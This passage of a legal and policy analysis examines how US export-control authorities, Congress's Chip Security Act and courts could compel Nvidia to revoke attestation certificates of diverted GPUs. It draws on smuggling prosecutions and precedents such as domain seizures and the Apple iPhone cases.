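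HARICA's argument would suit Nvidia well. Device certificates identify chips but not their owners, so somebody has to match them to the companies on the Entity List, which doesn't include serial numbers. A vendor could reasonably say this is a job for a public authority with the power to demand records. The Greek supervisor's involvement also shows that an issuer's refusal can bring in the government of the country where it operates, whichever country's sanctions started the dispute.

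Within days the banks had switched to TrustAsia, a Chinese authority. Their sites still used TrustAsia's certificates on 31 July, but in the following week seven major banks, including Sber and VTB, began using certificates from the Russian state authority. Mediazona doesn't explain why they left TrustAsia.

The switch could expose ordinary Russians to surveillance. Customers who use a foreign browser must install the state's root certificate themselves, and the browser will then accept certificates issued under that root for any website, including Gmail. The Russian state also controls equipment on the networks that carry the traffic, so it could impersonate a foreign site and read what people send. Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a similar certificate in 2019, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it.

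Russia's dependence on foreign certificate issuers is hard to measure because the published estimates come from interested parties. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service says about 90% of the Russian market still uses foreign certificates. Russia's ministry put GlobalSign's share at no more than 5%.

These events support the worry that political revocations encourage rival roots of trust, though adoption can be slow. Russia built its root within weeks of the first revocations, but the big banks avoided relying on it for four years while they could still get certificates that every browser accepted. They adopted it after losing two suppliers in two months and leaving a third. Owners of Nvidia GPUs have no second supplier, so a political revocation could push them towards a rival root much sooner.

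Building a local system would not be especially hard. Revocation leaves a GPU's identity key in place, and the matching public key appears in the certificate that Nvidia has already signed. A Chinese or Russian authority could inspect the chips in its own country, sign new certificates for the same keys and distribute a verifier that accepts them. Customers elsewhere would have no reason to trust those certificates, but a domestic cloud provider might not need their trust. Nvidia and BIS would stop receiving attestations from honest owners who moved to the local system, and would know less about where that country's chips were.

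## The US Bureau of Industry and Security and the Chip Security Act

HARICA, the Greek certificate authority, argued that a public authority should decide whose certificates fall under sanctions. For a diverted Nvidia chip, that would most obviously be BIS. But no statute or regulation expressly lets BIS order a certificate authority to revoke a certificate, and the agency doesn't appear to have tried.

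BIS gets most of its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers some activities by Americans, such as helping certain foreign military and intelligence services. The act mostly lets BIS forbid these activities or permit them on conditions, but revoking a chip's identity would require Nvidia to act. BIS would therefore have to bring about a revocation indirectly, by making it a condition of a sale or by forbidding Nvidia to keep vouching for the chip.

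### The tools BIS already has

Five of the agency's tools could affect a diverted chip, and they differ widely in what BIS has to show:

| Tool | What BIS must show | Hearing | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | Only that the condition serves the purposes of the controls | None, though the applicant can appeal within the agency | Set by the licence, which usually runs for four years |
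| Letter informing a company that it needs a licence | An unacceptable risk that the items will reach a forbidden use or user | None beforehand | Until BIS withdraws it |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts" | None beforehand, though the company can ask for removal | Indefinite |
| Temporary denial order | That the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation | None beforehand, though the company can appeal | Up to 180 days, renewable |
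| Full denial order | A past violation, by a preponderance of the evidence | Before an administrative law judge | A period stated in the order, often several years |

The simplest way for BIS to secure revocation is through a licence condition. It could refuse to license a shipment unless Nvidia agreed to put a chip's certificate on hold whenever the buyer couldn't account for the chip. Breaking a licence's terms is a violation, according to a summary of the rules by Wisconsin SBDC (2024), a state small-business centre. But conditions apply only to exports that need a licence. Until November 2026, a company could generally ship advanced accelerators to a Singaporean buyer without one, provided the buyer's headquarters and parent company were outside the restricted countries. Most of the chips now under suspicion in Southeast Asia therefore probably carry no conditions that BIS could enforce.

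BIS can act more quickly by letter. In April 2025 it told Nvidia, without first holding a public hearing or publishing a rule, that the company needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to about $5.5 billion. In the invented case, a similar letter could stop Nvidia from shipping more chips to the Singapore firm, but it would have no immediate effect on the 2,000 chips the firm already owned.

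BIS can sometimes regulate chips that are already abroad, because its definition of a transfer includes a change of end use or end user within one country. Commerce's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres uses this idea. An operator can need a licence if it starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator that was already serving the same Chinese customer may not have made any change that triggers the rule.

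The Entity List has the same weakness, as the Megaspeed listing showed. A committee with members from several departments can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. In theory, the other departments could have outvoted Commerce on Megaspeed long before November 2026. But BIS chairs the committee and publishes the listings, which may be what Bessent meant when he said that BIS "has the pen".

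### Denial orders and the ban on servicing

Denial orders reach further than the other tools because they affect goods that a company already has. Under the standard terms in the export regulations, nobody may service an item exported from the United States that a denied person owns, possesses or controls. The terms define servicing as "installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing". Attestation compares a chip's identity and firmware with what the vendor expects, so BIS could plausibly treat it as testing.

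If that reading is right, a denial order against the Singapore firm would require Nvidia to stop attesting all 2,000 of the firm's GPUs, including the 1,400 still reporting normally, because an order applies to the owner rather than to particular chips. The order might not cover some of the hardware, because the ban mainly applies to items exported from the United States. A GPU shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a server maker in Asia might fall outside it unless the attestation service used software or equipment exported from the United States.

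BIS can issue a temporary order very quickly. Its enforcement staff request the order from the agency's own assistant secretary without telling the company. BIS (2023) explained that a violation can be "imminent" in time or in likelihood, so officials don't need to know when the next shipment will leave. Since that year's rule, BIS can also seek renewals longer than 180 days against a company with a pattern of repeated violations. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, but only on the ground that the evidence doesn't support the finding of an imminent violation. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the appeal does not suspend the order.

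That test concerns future violations, so it is harder to meet if the 600 chips have already gone. BIS would have to argue that the firm was likely to divert more chips or move the missing ones again. A full denial order is better suited to past conduct. BIS must bring formal charges, and the company can contest them before the judge, but the judge only recommends a decision. BIS makes the final decision itself, since the under secretary who runs it can affirm, modify or vacate the recommendation, according to Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Part 766*, an unofficial copy of the enforcement rules.

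A ban on servicing also does not necessarily stop equipment from being used. In April 2022 BIS issued temporary denial orders against Aeroflot and other Russian airlines, which cut them off from lawful American parts and maintenance, but Aeroflot kept flying Western aircraft. GPUs need even less outside support than aircraft, so a ban might have little effect on an owner with no customers who check certificates.

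### General Prohibition Ten

Export controls still affect everybody who deals with a chip after it has been smuggled, through General Prohibition Ten, the same rule that exposes Nvidia to penalties if it knowingly keeps supplying a smuggler. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that the controls do nothing to reduce the harm a smuggled chip could do, which is largely true of the chip's computing power.

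The matching provision in the regulations, as BIS publishes it, forbids anyone to sell, store, use, transport, finance "or otherwise service" an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. The prohibition applies even if no order has been issued. It has no licence exceptions, and BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* states that it also binds people outside the United States.

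This suggests that a chip's identity could be withdrawn without anyone having the power to order it. Suppose Nvidia learns that a GPU was illegally moved to China. Each time its status service returns "good" for that GPU, Nvidia arguably services an item connected to a violation. If so, it would have to stop returning "good" to comply with the law.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on the meaning of "service". Nvidia could reply that it only answers a question about a certificate, and that the answer goes to whoever is checking the certificate, who may have no connection with the smuggler. The checker's own software does most of the testing. BIS could answer that the rule also covers financing, which involves no contact with the goods, and that a rented GPU can be worth more when Nvidia vouches for it. No published ruling or guidance appears to settle the point for attestation. Repairs,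 technical support and a Fleet Intelligence account are easier cases, because Nvidia provides those to the chip's operator.

The rule also requires knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability. Suppose Nvidia concludes that 400 of the 600 silent chips have left Singapore illegally and 200 are in a warehouse, but can't tell which are which. Each chip then has a two-thirds chance of having been diverted, and the regulations don't specify whether that is high enough. BIS tells companies to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an unlawful destination or use. A customer who won't explain 600 missing chips is surely one. A company that finds a red flag must ask more questions, but the red flag doesn't identify which chips were diverted.

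BIS could supply the missing knowledge itself, and it has done something similar twice. In March 2022 it published a list of about 100 aircraft that it believed had flown to Russia in breach of new export controls. It warned that refuelling, maintaining or repairing any of them, anywhere in the world, could violate General Prohibition Ten. In May 2025 it issued a similar warning about Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which it said Huawei had probably made in breach of US controls. Neither notice was an order, but a company that ignored one would have found it hard to claim later that it didn't know.

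A letter to Nvidia listing 600 serial numbers would work the same way. Nvidia's lawyers would probably advise it to stop attesting those chips the same day, even if they doubted that attestation counted as a service. BIS would get most of the effect of a revocation without holding a hearing, notifying the owner or setting an end date. Because Nvidia would have made the decision, BIS would not have to take formal responsibility for it.

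Nvidia could comply with General Prohibition Ten without publishing a revocation, though. It could return a status of "unknown" instead, and the owner would then have no stated reason to contest.

The rule could also hinder the investigation if BIS enforced it strictly. If Nvidia stopped communicating with a diverted chip, it would lose the readings that might show where the chip was. Even the owner might break the law by shipping the chip back to Singapore, since the rule covers transport. The regulations let people ask BIS for permission to handle unlawfully exported goods, so BIS could allow both the monitoring and the return. A letter listing serial numbers should include that permission.

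### Why courts rarely intervene

Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act would be an obstacle for an owner who wanted to challenge BIS. It exempts the agency from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets a court overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks adequate evidence. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments.

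The owner can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or went beyond its statutory powers, but both claims are hard to win. Esquel, a textile group, sued after BIS put one of its Chinese subsidiaries on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. The court asked whether BIS had broken a clear limit in the statute, a much narrower question than whether the allegation was true.

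The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi was more successful in 2021, when it challenged the Defense Department's decision to designate it a Chinese military company under a different law. The Administrative Procedure Act applied, so the judge could examine the evidence. The department had relied partly on an award that the Chinese government had given Xiaomi's founder. The judge found the department's case unconvincing and blocked the designation, which the department later dropped.

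An owner accused of diversion would much prefer the court review that Xiaomi got. BIS has a fair argument for secrecy when its evidence comes from informants or intelligence agencies, but most evidence about a missing GPU would be shipping records and device readings, which a judge could examine with little risk to national security.

### The Chip Security Act in its first versions

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act since May 2025. The bill deals mainly with finding diverted chips, and the published versions don't mention revoking certificates. But its details would determine what BIS knows and whether it could demand that chips do more than report their location.

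The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May, would give the Commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced, has nearly the same wording.

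Both bills also directed Commerce to study further measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Commerce would have to make any measures the secretary judged appropriate mandatory within two years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that modifying a chip's functionality could mean degrading its performance or installing a kill switch.

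By July 2025 a House draft included a clause about kill switches and had extended the deadline for location checks to a year. Huizenga tried to attach a later version to that year's defence bill. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

### What would trigger a report to BIS

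The committee changed the reporting duty in a way that matters for innocent owners. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the new wording. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever security mechanisms "fail to confirm" that a chip had not gone illegally to a destination of concern, but they would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

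Under the 2025 wording, the fact that 600 chips had stopped responding might not count as credible information by itself, so an exporter could investigate before reporting anything. Under the committee's wording, the exporter would have to report every chip that was still not responding after the time allowed for repairs, including the 200 in the warehouse. If 1% of the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia says it monitors failed their checks in a month, BIS would receive 1,000 reports, and most might be about broken network equipment.

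A low threshold is reasonable for a report that only leads to an inspection. It would be a poor basis for revoking a certificate, because it would move the burden of proof to the owner. BIS could avoid this by publishing two standards, one for inspecting a chip and a higher one for revoking its certificate.

Huizenga filed another version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the current defence bill on 28 June 2026. Under this version, the final rule only "may" include a reporting requirement, so Commerce would decide whether to impose one.

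The June text also lets the secretary verify each exported chip's owner and location, record its current user and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells or distributes it. Those records would help BIS considerably, since CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that Commerce had no reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. Rehman argues that keeping the record should be compulsory. That seems right if the government ever intends to act against individual chips, because an incomplete registry would lead it to accuse the wrong owners.

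The mechanisms could be simple. Exporters might satisfy the requirement with periodic inventories at the buyer's site or written confirmations from an American company that controls the machines. The bill calls these confirmations "attestations", but they are unrelated to a chip's cryptographic attestation. Rehman objects that periodic audits are easy to prepare for unless some are unannounced.

Another permitted method is to time a chip's replies. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with H100s. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600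 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there couldn't answer a Singaporean server that fast. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can also delay replies from a nearby chip.

This check depends on the identity that a revocation would withdraw. If the landmark server rejected revoked certificates, officials could not use the system to locate a diverted chip just when they were trying to find it. Under the committee's reporting rule, a wrongly revoked chip would also trigger a new report of possible diversion, because it could no longer confirm its location. BIS would need the server to keep accepting location replies from chips on hold, even while cloud customers treated their certificates as suspect.

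### Whether the bill forbids kill switches

Supporters and opponents of the bill disagree about its effect on kill switches. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that the bill could lead to them.

The centre's warning fits the original bills, which required Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The June 2026 text drops that reference, but Commerce must still study any other method it considers suitable for preventing unauthorised use. Commerce can choose whether to require an enhanced mechanism.

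The fund's claim is too strong even for the newer text. Under the clause, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The law would therefore not compel Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not clearly prohibit Commerce from requiring one. The same list protects the department's other enforcement powers, so BIS could still try to impose a kill switch through a licence condition, with or without the new law.

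The clause still helps a company resisting such a condition, because it is evidence that Congress didn't expect one. A flat ban would be clearer. Congress could write that the secretary "may not require" mechanisms that stop or slow a chip, and then decide separately whether BIS should have any power over certificates.

Revocation falls awkwardly between the two. BIS could say that revocation doesn't hinder functionality, because the chip keeps computing. But if an owner's customers insist on attestation, a revoked certificate might well "hinder the capability" of the product. Congress should address certificates explicitly if it doesn't want Commerce to settle the question later.

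### The state of the bill in December 2026

Nvidia's industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia itself may have been less doubtful. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

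On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the annual defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. People familiar with the talks told her the bills had changed little. Congress has passed the package every year for more than half a century, but it still had to pass this one, and negotiators had not released the final text.

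The exact wording will determine whether reporting is compulsory, whether the kill-switch clause has changed and, probably, whether owners can challenge what BIS does with the reports. The June text extends section 1762 to the new programme, along with section 1761(h), which keeps information that BIS collects confidential. Together, these sections could stop an owner from seeing the report that led BIS to act and from asking a judge whether it justified the action.

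At first, the June text would not cover most chips already abroad, because it applies to a chip when somebody exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A GPU that stayed in the same rack with the same user would need no location check, even if the sale had been suspicious.

### Foster's plan for a licence to run

Foster, a physicist who designed computer chips earlier in his career, has proposed going further than the bill he now cosponsors. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to track chips after sale and to stop them from starting up if they lacked a proper licence under export controls. He accepted that the second would be harder to build but thought it was time to begin discussing it.

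His plan resembles the offline licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe. Unlike revocation, it could stop smuggled chips from working even in a private data centre.

The plan would also share the main danger of those licences, because officials could cut off an honest owner just by not answering a renewal request. If each of the Singapore firm's 2,000 GPUs earned $2 an hour, a month's delay would cost the firm about $2.9 million, and there would be no BIS finding to appeal. Export licences already work this way for goods that haven't left the country, but a mistake costs more once the owner has paid for the hardware and signed up customers.

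The danger would depend on the details. A licence could renew automatically unless BIS made a written finding, and the chip could keep running for a few months after a missed renewal. Someone other than Nvidia could hold the backup signing key in case the licensing service failed. These protections would help honest owners but would also give a smuggler a few extra months of computing, which seems acceptable while the technology is unproven.

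The kill-switch clause is hard to reconcile with this plan, since a chip that won't start without permission has hindered functionality. The clause probably made the bill easier to pass, but it also means that Foster's second aim would most likely need either a new law or a Commerce secretary willing to rely on older powers.

### The government's own interests

BIS doesn't profit from chip sales as Nvidia does, but it belongs to an administration with commercial and diplomatic aims. According to Eastland, Treasury and the National Security Council directed Commerce to issue the November 2026 data-centre rule. Pressure from other departments made the controls stricter in that case, but it could equally make them looser.

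Nvidia also has considerable influence over policy. In 2025, with White House support, it led a lobbying effort that removed the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before they were sold to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Jensen Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The $5 million figure comes from an opponent of Nvidia. Eastland reports that Trump also helped arrange Huang's return as chief executive.

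The Chip Security Act would give Nvidia another chance to seek a waiver. Under the June text, Commerce could waive the Act's requirements if they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness and certain other conditions applied. The secretary would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance. Most of the relevant sales data would presumably come from the chipmakers that wanted the waiver.

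The government has also sought a share of chip revenue. In August 2025 Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. That December he agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 there for a 25% share. The law forbids Commerce to charge a fee for considering a licence application, and Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation implementing the 15% arrangement. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff that covered H200s passing through the United States on their way to China.

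Such a stake could bias enforcement in two directions. The government would lose money by cutting off a licensed Chinese buyer, so officials might hesitate to accuse one. It gets no share of smuggled sales, so officials also have a reason to pursue smugglers who compete with the licensed trade. At $30,000 a chip, a 25% share of 600 chips would be $4.5 million. That sum is trivial for the government but awkward for an agency that has to persuade a foreign owner that it cares only about security. The conflict has eased for now because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

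Limited staff may matter more from day to day. BIS had only about a dozen export-control officers posted abroad in 2024. If a new reporting rule produced 1,000 failed checks a month, each officer would have more than 80 to investigate, on top of checks on every other kind of controlled product. Officials might then ignore most reports, which would let smugglers escape, or act without visiting anyone, which would do the most harm to small foreign companies that couldn't afford Washington lawyers.

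The case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE is the best evidence that politics can override even a formal BIS decision. In April 2018 BIS activated a seven-year denial order against ZTE after finding that it had lied about disciplining employees involved in earlier violations. ZTE depended on American components and said within weeks that its main operations had stopped. On 13 May Trump wrote that too many jobs in China had been lost and that he had told Commerce to "get it done". BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow.

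ZTE got relief because its government could raise the matter with the president during trade talks, though the settlement may have been reasonable and the penalty was large. The owner of 600 GPUs in Singapore would be unlikely to get such help, so it would depend much more on the hearing and judicial review that current rules mostly omit.

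## Courts: seizure, forfeiture and orders to a third party

A chip owner accused by BIS has to make most of its case to BIS. In court, an independent judge would apply a known standard of proof and could penalize Nvidia for contempt if it ignored the resulting order. American prosecutors have already taken several AI chip smugglers to court, and judges have long been able to order companies not suspected of a crime to help with investigations.

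### Prosecuting the smugglers

By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed that Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* summarises. In three of the recent cases, the authorities recovered very different amounts of hardware:

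| Case | Allegation | Hardware the authorities stopped | Charges became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Four people exported 400 A100 GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand and tried to export more | Ten supercomputers with H100 GPUs, and 50 separate H200 GPUs | November 2025 |
| Texas (Operation Gatekeeper) | A network exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs | Part of a seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash | December 2025 |
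| New York (Super Micro) | Three people diverted servers from a $2.5 billion series of sales | None mentioned in the announcement | March 2026 |

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that the Florida defendants bought GPUs through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never dealt in property. Prosecutors want the court to order forfeiture of the 50 H200s, which would transfer ownership to the government. In the Texas case, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, "SANDKYAN". The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* adds that one executive discussed inventing a story to get GPUs released after federal agents detained them.

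The New York case is much larger. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, with three counts each: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a Southeast Asian company order the servers and send them on to China in unmarked boxes. The evidence includes false paperwork, encrypted messages about delivery locations in China, and surveillance footage.

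Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

The surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto non-working replica servers. Prosecutors say the group staged thousands of these replicas, first for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025 and later for a Commerce Department inspection. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Super Micro's compliance staff had put holds on some shipments. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

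Attestation could have exposed this trick. Anyone can move a sticker, but a replica without a GPU can't produce a report signed with a key Nvidia fused into the silicon. If inspectors had switched on a random sample of the servers and requested signed reports, they would have found the replicas quickly. A court may therefore find a chip's identity more useful as evidence than as something to revoke.

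The criminal cases have been slow. At least $510 million of the servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but prosecutors did not announce charges until ten months later. Sun pleaded guilty 17 months after the shipments, and the court will not sentence him until September 2027. Liaw's trial has slipped from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that could matter to his defence, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). In a separate case, the FBI and its partners arrested a California businessman, Greg Lui, in October 2026 over shipments that allegedly began in 2023.

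Smuggled chips could train models throughout such a delay, so a conviction comes too late to be the normal trigger for revocation. Seizure is faster, but the authorities seem to have recovered hardware mainly before it reached China. Nvidia can revoke a GPU's certificate just as easily after the chip gets there, but this would matter only if somebody checks the certificate.

### Proof about a person and proof about a chip

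American law generally demands stronger proof as the consequences become more serious. Investigators usually need a warrant to seize property, and a judge must find probable cause before issuing one. The Supreme Court has described probable cause as a fair probability, which is less than "more likely than not". The judge normally decides from an agent's sworn statement, without hearing from the owner.

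A civil forfeiture case is a lawsuit against the property itself, so the government doesn't have to convict anybody. Since a reform in 2000, it has generally had to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. An owner who knew nothing about the crime can keep the property but has to prove they didn't know.

But Congress left several older statutes out of the reform, including a 1917 law on attempts to export goods illegally, which fits smuggled GPUs well. Under that law, the government needs only probable cause, and the owner must then prove that the property should not be forfeited. A wrongly accused chip owner might therefore get weaker protection in court than a television maker gets under the HDCP licence, where the accuser must prove its case to an arbitrator.

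To convict someone, prosecutors must prove that person's guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but they can prove a conspiracy to smuggle servers without showing where each one ended up. After a conviction, the court decides separately which property is connected to the crime, usually by a preponderance of the evidence, and other people who claim the property can then ask for it back.

A revocation order would need a list of the chips it covers. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 GPUs for about $7.6 million in one purchase. At that price, the $300 million of equipment in his case would be nearly 1,100 servers, or about 8,500 chips at the usual eight GPUs per server. A court would have to identify each chip, probably by matching the server makers' records with Nvidia's.

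The preponderance standard can also go wrong when the accuser knows how many chips are missing but not which ones. In the Singapore example, each of the firm's 600 silent chips has a two-thirds chance of having been diverted, so a judge who looked only at that ratio could find that every one of them was more likely than not diverted. An order covering all 600 would be wrong about the 200 in the warehouse.

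Legal theorists know this problem from a 1977 puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. If nobody kept ticket records, the organiser could apparently win a lawsuit against any spectator, even one who paid, because 501 of the 1,000 did not. Courts often resist such reasoning. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), an unidentified bus had forced the plaintiff off the road, and the main evidence against the bus company was that it alone was licensed to run buses on that street. Massachusetts's highest court rejected the claim. A judge considering revocation should likewise ask for evidence about each chip, such as a shipping record or its last signed report.

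### Domain names and the companies that control them

American authorities already use courts to withdraw one kind of digital identity, the website domain name. Since 2010 they have seized many of these names over alleged counterfeiting, piracy and other crimes. A judge issues a warrant after an agent shows probable cause to treat the name as forfeitable property. For a name ending in .com, the agent can serve the warrant on Verisign, the Virginia company that runs the registry. Verisign then redirects the name, often to a page with a government notice. Verisign is not accused of wrongdoing, and the website's owner may learn of the case from the notice.

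Control of the registry can matter more than the owner's location. In 2012 US authorities seized the gambling site bodog.com's domain name through Verisign, the American company that runs the .com registry, even though the owner had registered the name through a Canadian company. An American court can similarly give Nvidia orders about certificates for chips anywhere in the world.

In February 2011, authorities seized mooo.com, a shared domain, during a child-pornography investigation. Visitors to about 84,000 unrelated sites saw a notice linking those sites to the crime until officials reversed the seizure a few days later. An order to revoke a certificate for an entire GPU model would similarly harm owners who had no connection to the case.

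The other mistake lasted much longer. In November 2010 agents seized Dajaz1.com, a hip-hop blog, over alleged copyright infringement. The government kept the domain for a year, obtaining extensions under seal, and then returned it without filing a forfeiture case. Court records released later showed that officials had been waiting for evidence from the recording industry. A judge had approved the original seizure, but the owner never got a hearing to contest the claim.

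The government can take ownership of a domain name and point it somewhere else, whereas a chip's certificate is Nvidia's own statement about a piece of hardware. Forfeiture of the chip itself would be a simpler legal route. The United States would then own the chip and could ask Nvidia, as any owner might, to revoke the certificate. American courts can hear some forfeiture cases about property abroad, but the government would usually need another country's help to collect the hardware.

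### Making an uninvolved company help

The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for records about Super Micro products and Megaspeed, and that they regard the company as a witness, not a target. A subpoena could help a court identify which GPUs went to a suspected smuggler, but it could not make Nvidia revoke those GPUs' certificates.

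The most likely source of a broader power is the All Writs Act, which dates from 1789. It lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate in aid of" the authority they already have. A judge can't use it to start a case, so the order would have to support an existing matter, such as a warrant, a prosecution or a forfeiture.

The leading case on orders to third parties is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). FBI agents investigating illegal gambling had permission to install pen registers, which record the numbers dialed from a phone, but the telephone company refused to lease them the lines they needed to install the devices discreetly. The Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold an order requiring the company to help. It noted that the suspects were using the company's own lines, that the company was a regulated utility that routinely used pen registers itself,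 and that the work was cheap, paid for and necessary to the surveillance. It also warned that judges may not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties.

In February 2016 two magistrate judges reached opposite conclusions about whether a court could order Apple to help the government get into a locked iPhone. In California, Sheri Pym ordered the company to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a phone belonging to the employer of a gunman in the San Bernardino attack. Apple objected, partly on the ground that making it write and sign code would force it to speak. The government withdrew its request in March after an outside party helped it open the phone, so no higher court decided the matter.

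In a Brooklyn drug case, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to make Apple unlock a suspect's iPhone, even though Apple could do it and had helped in many earlier cases. He considered Apple too remote from the crime and the burden on it unreasonable. He also thought Congress had considered giving the government this power and decided against it. Other judges don't have to follow his decision, but Nvidia's lawyers would almost certainly cite it to oppose an order to revoke a chip's identity.

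Nvidia falls between the two companies. Like Apple, it no longer owns the device it sold. But like the telephone company, it runs a service that a smuggler may be using. The service confirms to a cloud firm's customers that a GPU is genuine, even if it was smuggled. The connection would be much weaker for a GPU in a private data centre that never contacts Nvidia.

Changing a certificate's status would take Nvidia little work, since it already runs the status service. Its better objection would be that foreign buyers would trust its chips less, and Orenstein gave weight to similar concerns about Apple's customers. Nvidia could also make Apple's free-speech argument with some force, because "revoked" is a statement in Nvidia's name about whether it vouches for a chip. An order to build a new mechanism for disabling chips would be much more like the California order.

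A court is more likely to order revocation of chips that it has already declared forfeit than of chips still awaiting a forfeiture trial. Judges can restrain property before trial to keep it available for forfeiture, but revocation makes a chip less valuable without making it easier to collect, so prosecutors would have to explain how it helps the court. They might argue that a hold on the chip's identity would deter second-hand buyers, which seems plausible for buyers who need verified hardware.

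If Congress passes the Chip Security Act with a clause on kill switches and none on certificates, a judge who reasons as Orenstein did might conclude that lawmakers had decided against revocation, while another might think they had not considered it. An express power to order revocation, with a standard of proof and a right to a hearing, would be far better than leaving judges to guess what Congress intended.

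### The order to lock RIPE NCC's records

A registry that received a vaguer order challenged it. In 2011 the FBI was investigating DNSChanger, malware that sent victims' internet lookups to criminals' servers. The suspects had registered internet addresses with RIPE NCC, an association in Amsterdam that distributes and records them. On 3 November William Pauley, a federal judge in New York, ordered RIPE NCC and the world's four other regional registries to stop the suspects from transferring or altering their records.

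RIPE NCC reported that Dutch police told it on 8 November 2011 to lock the records of four address blocks until 22 March 2012. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, noted that ARIN, the American registry, seemed to have cooperated without question. RIPE NCC also obeyed the police, but asked its lawyers whether it had to.

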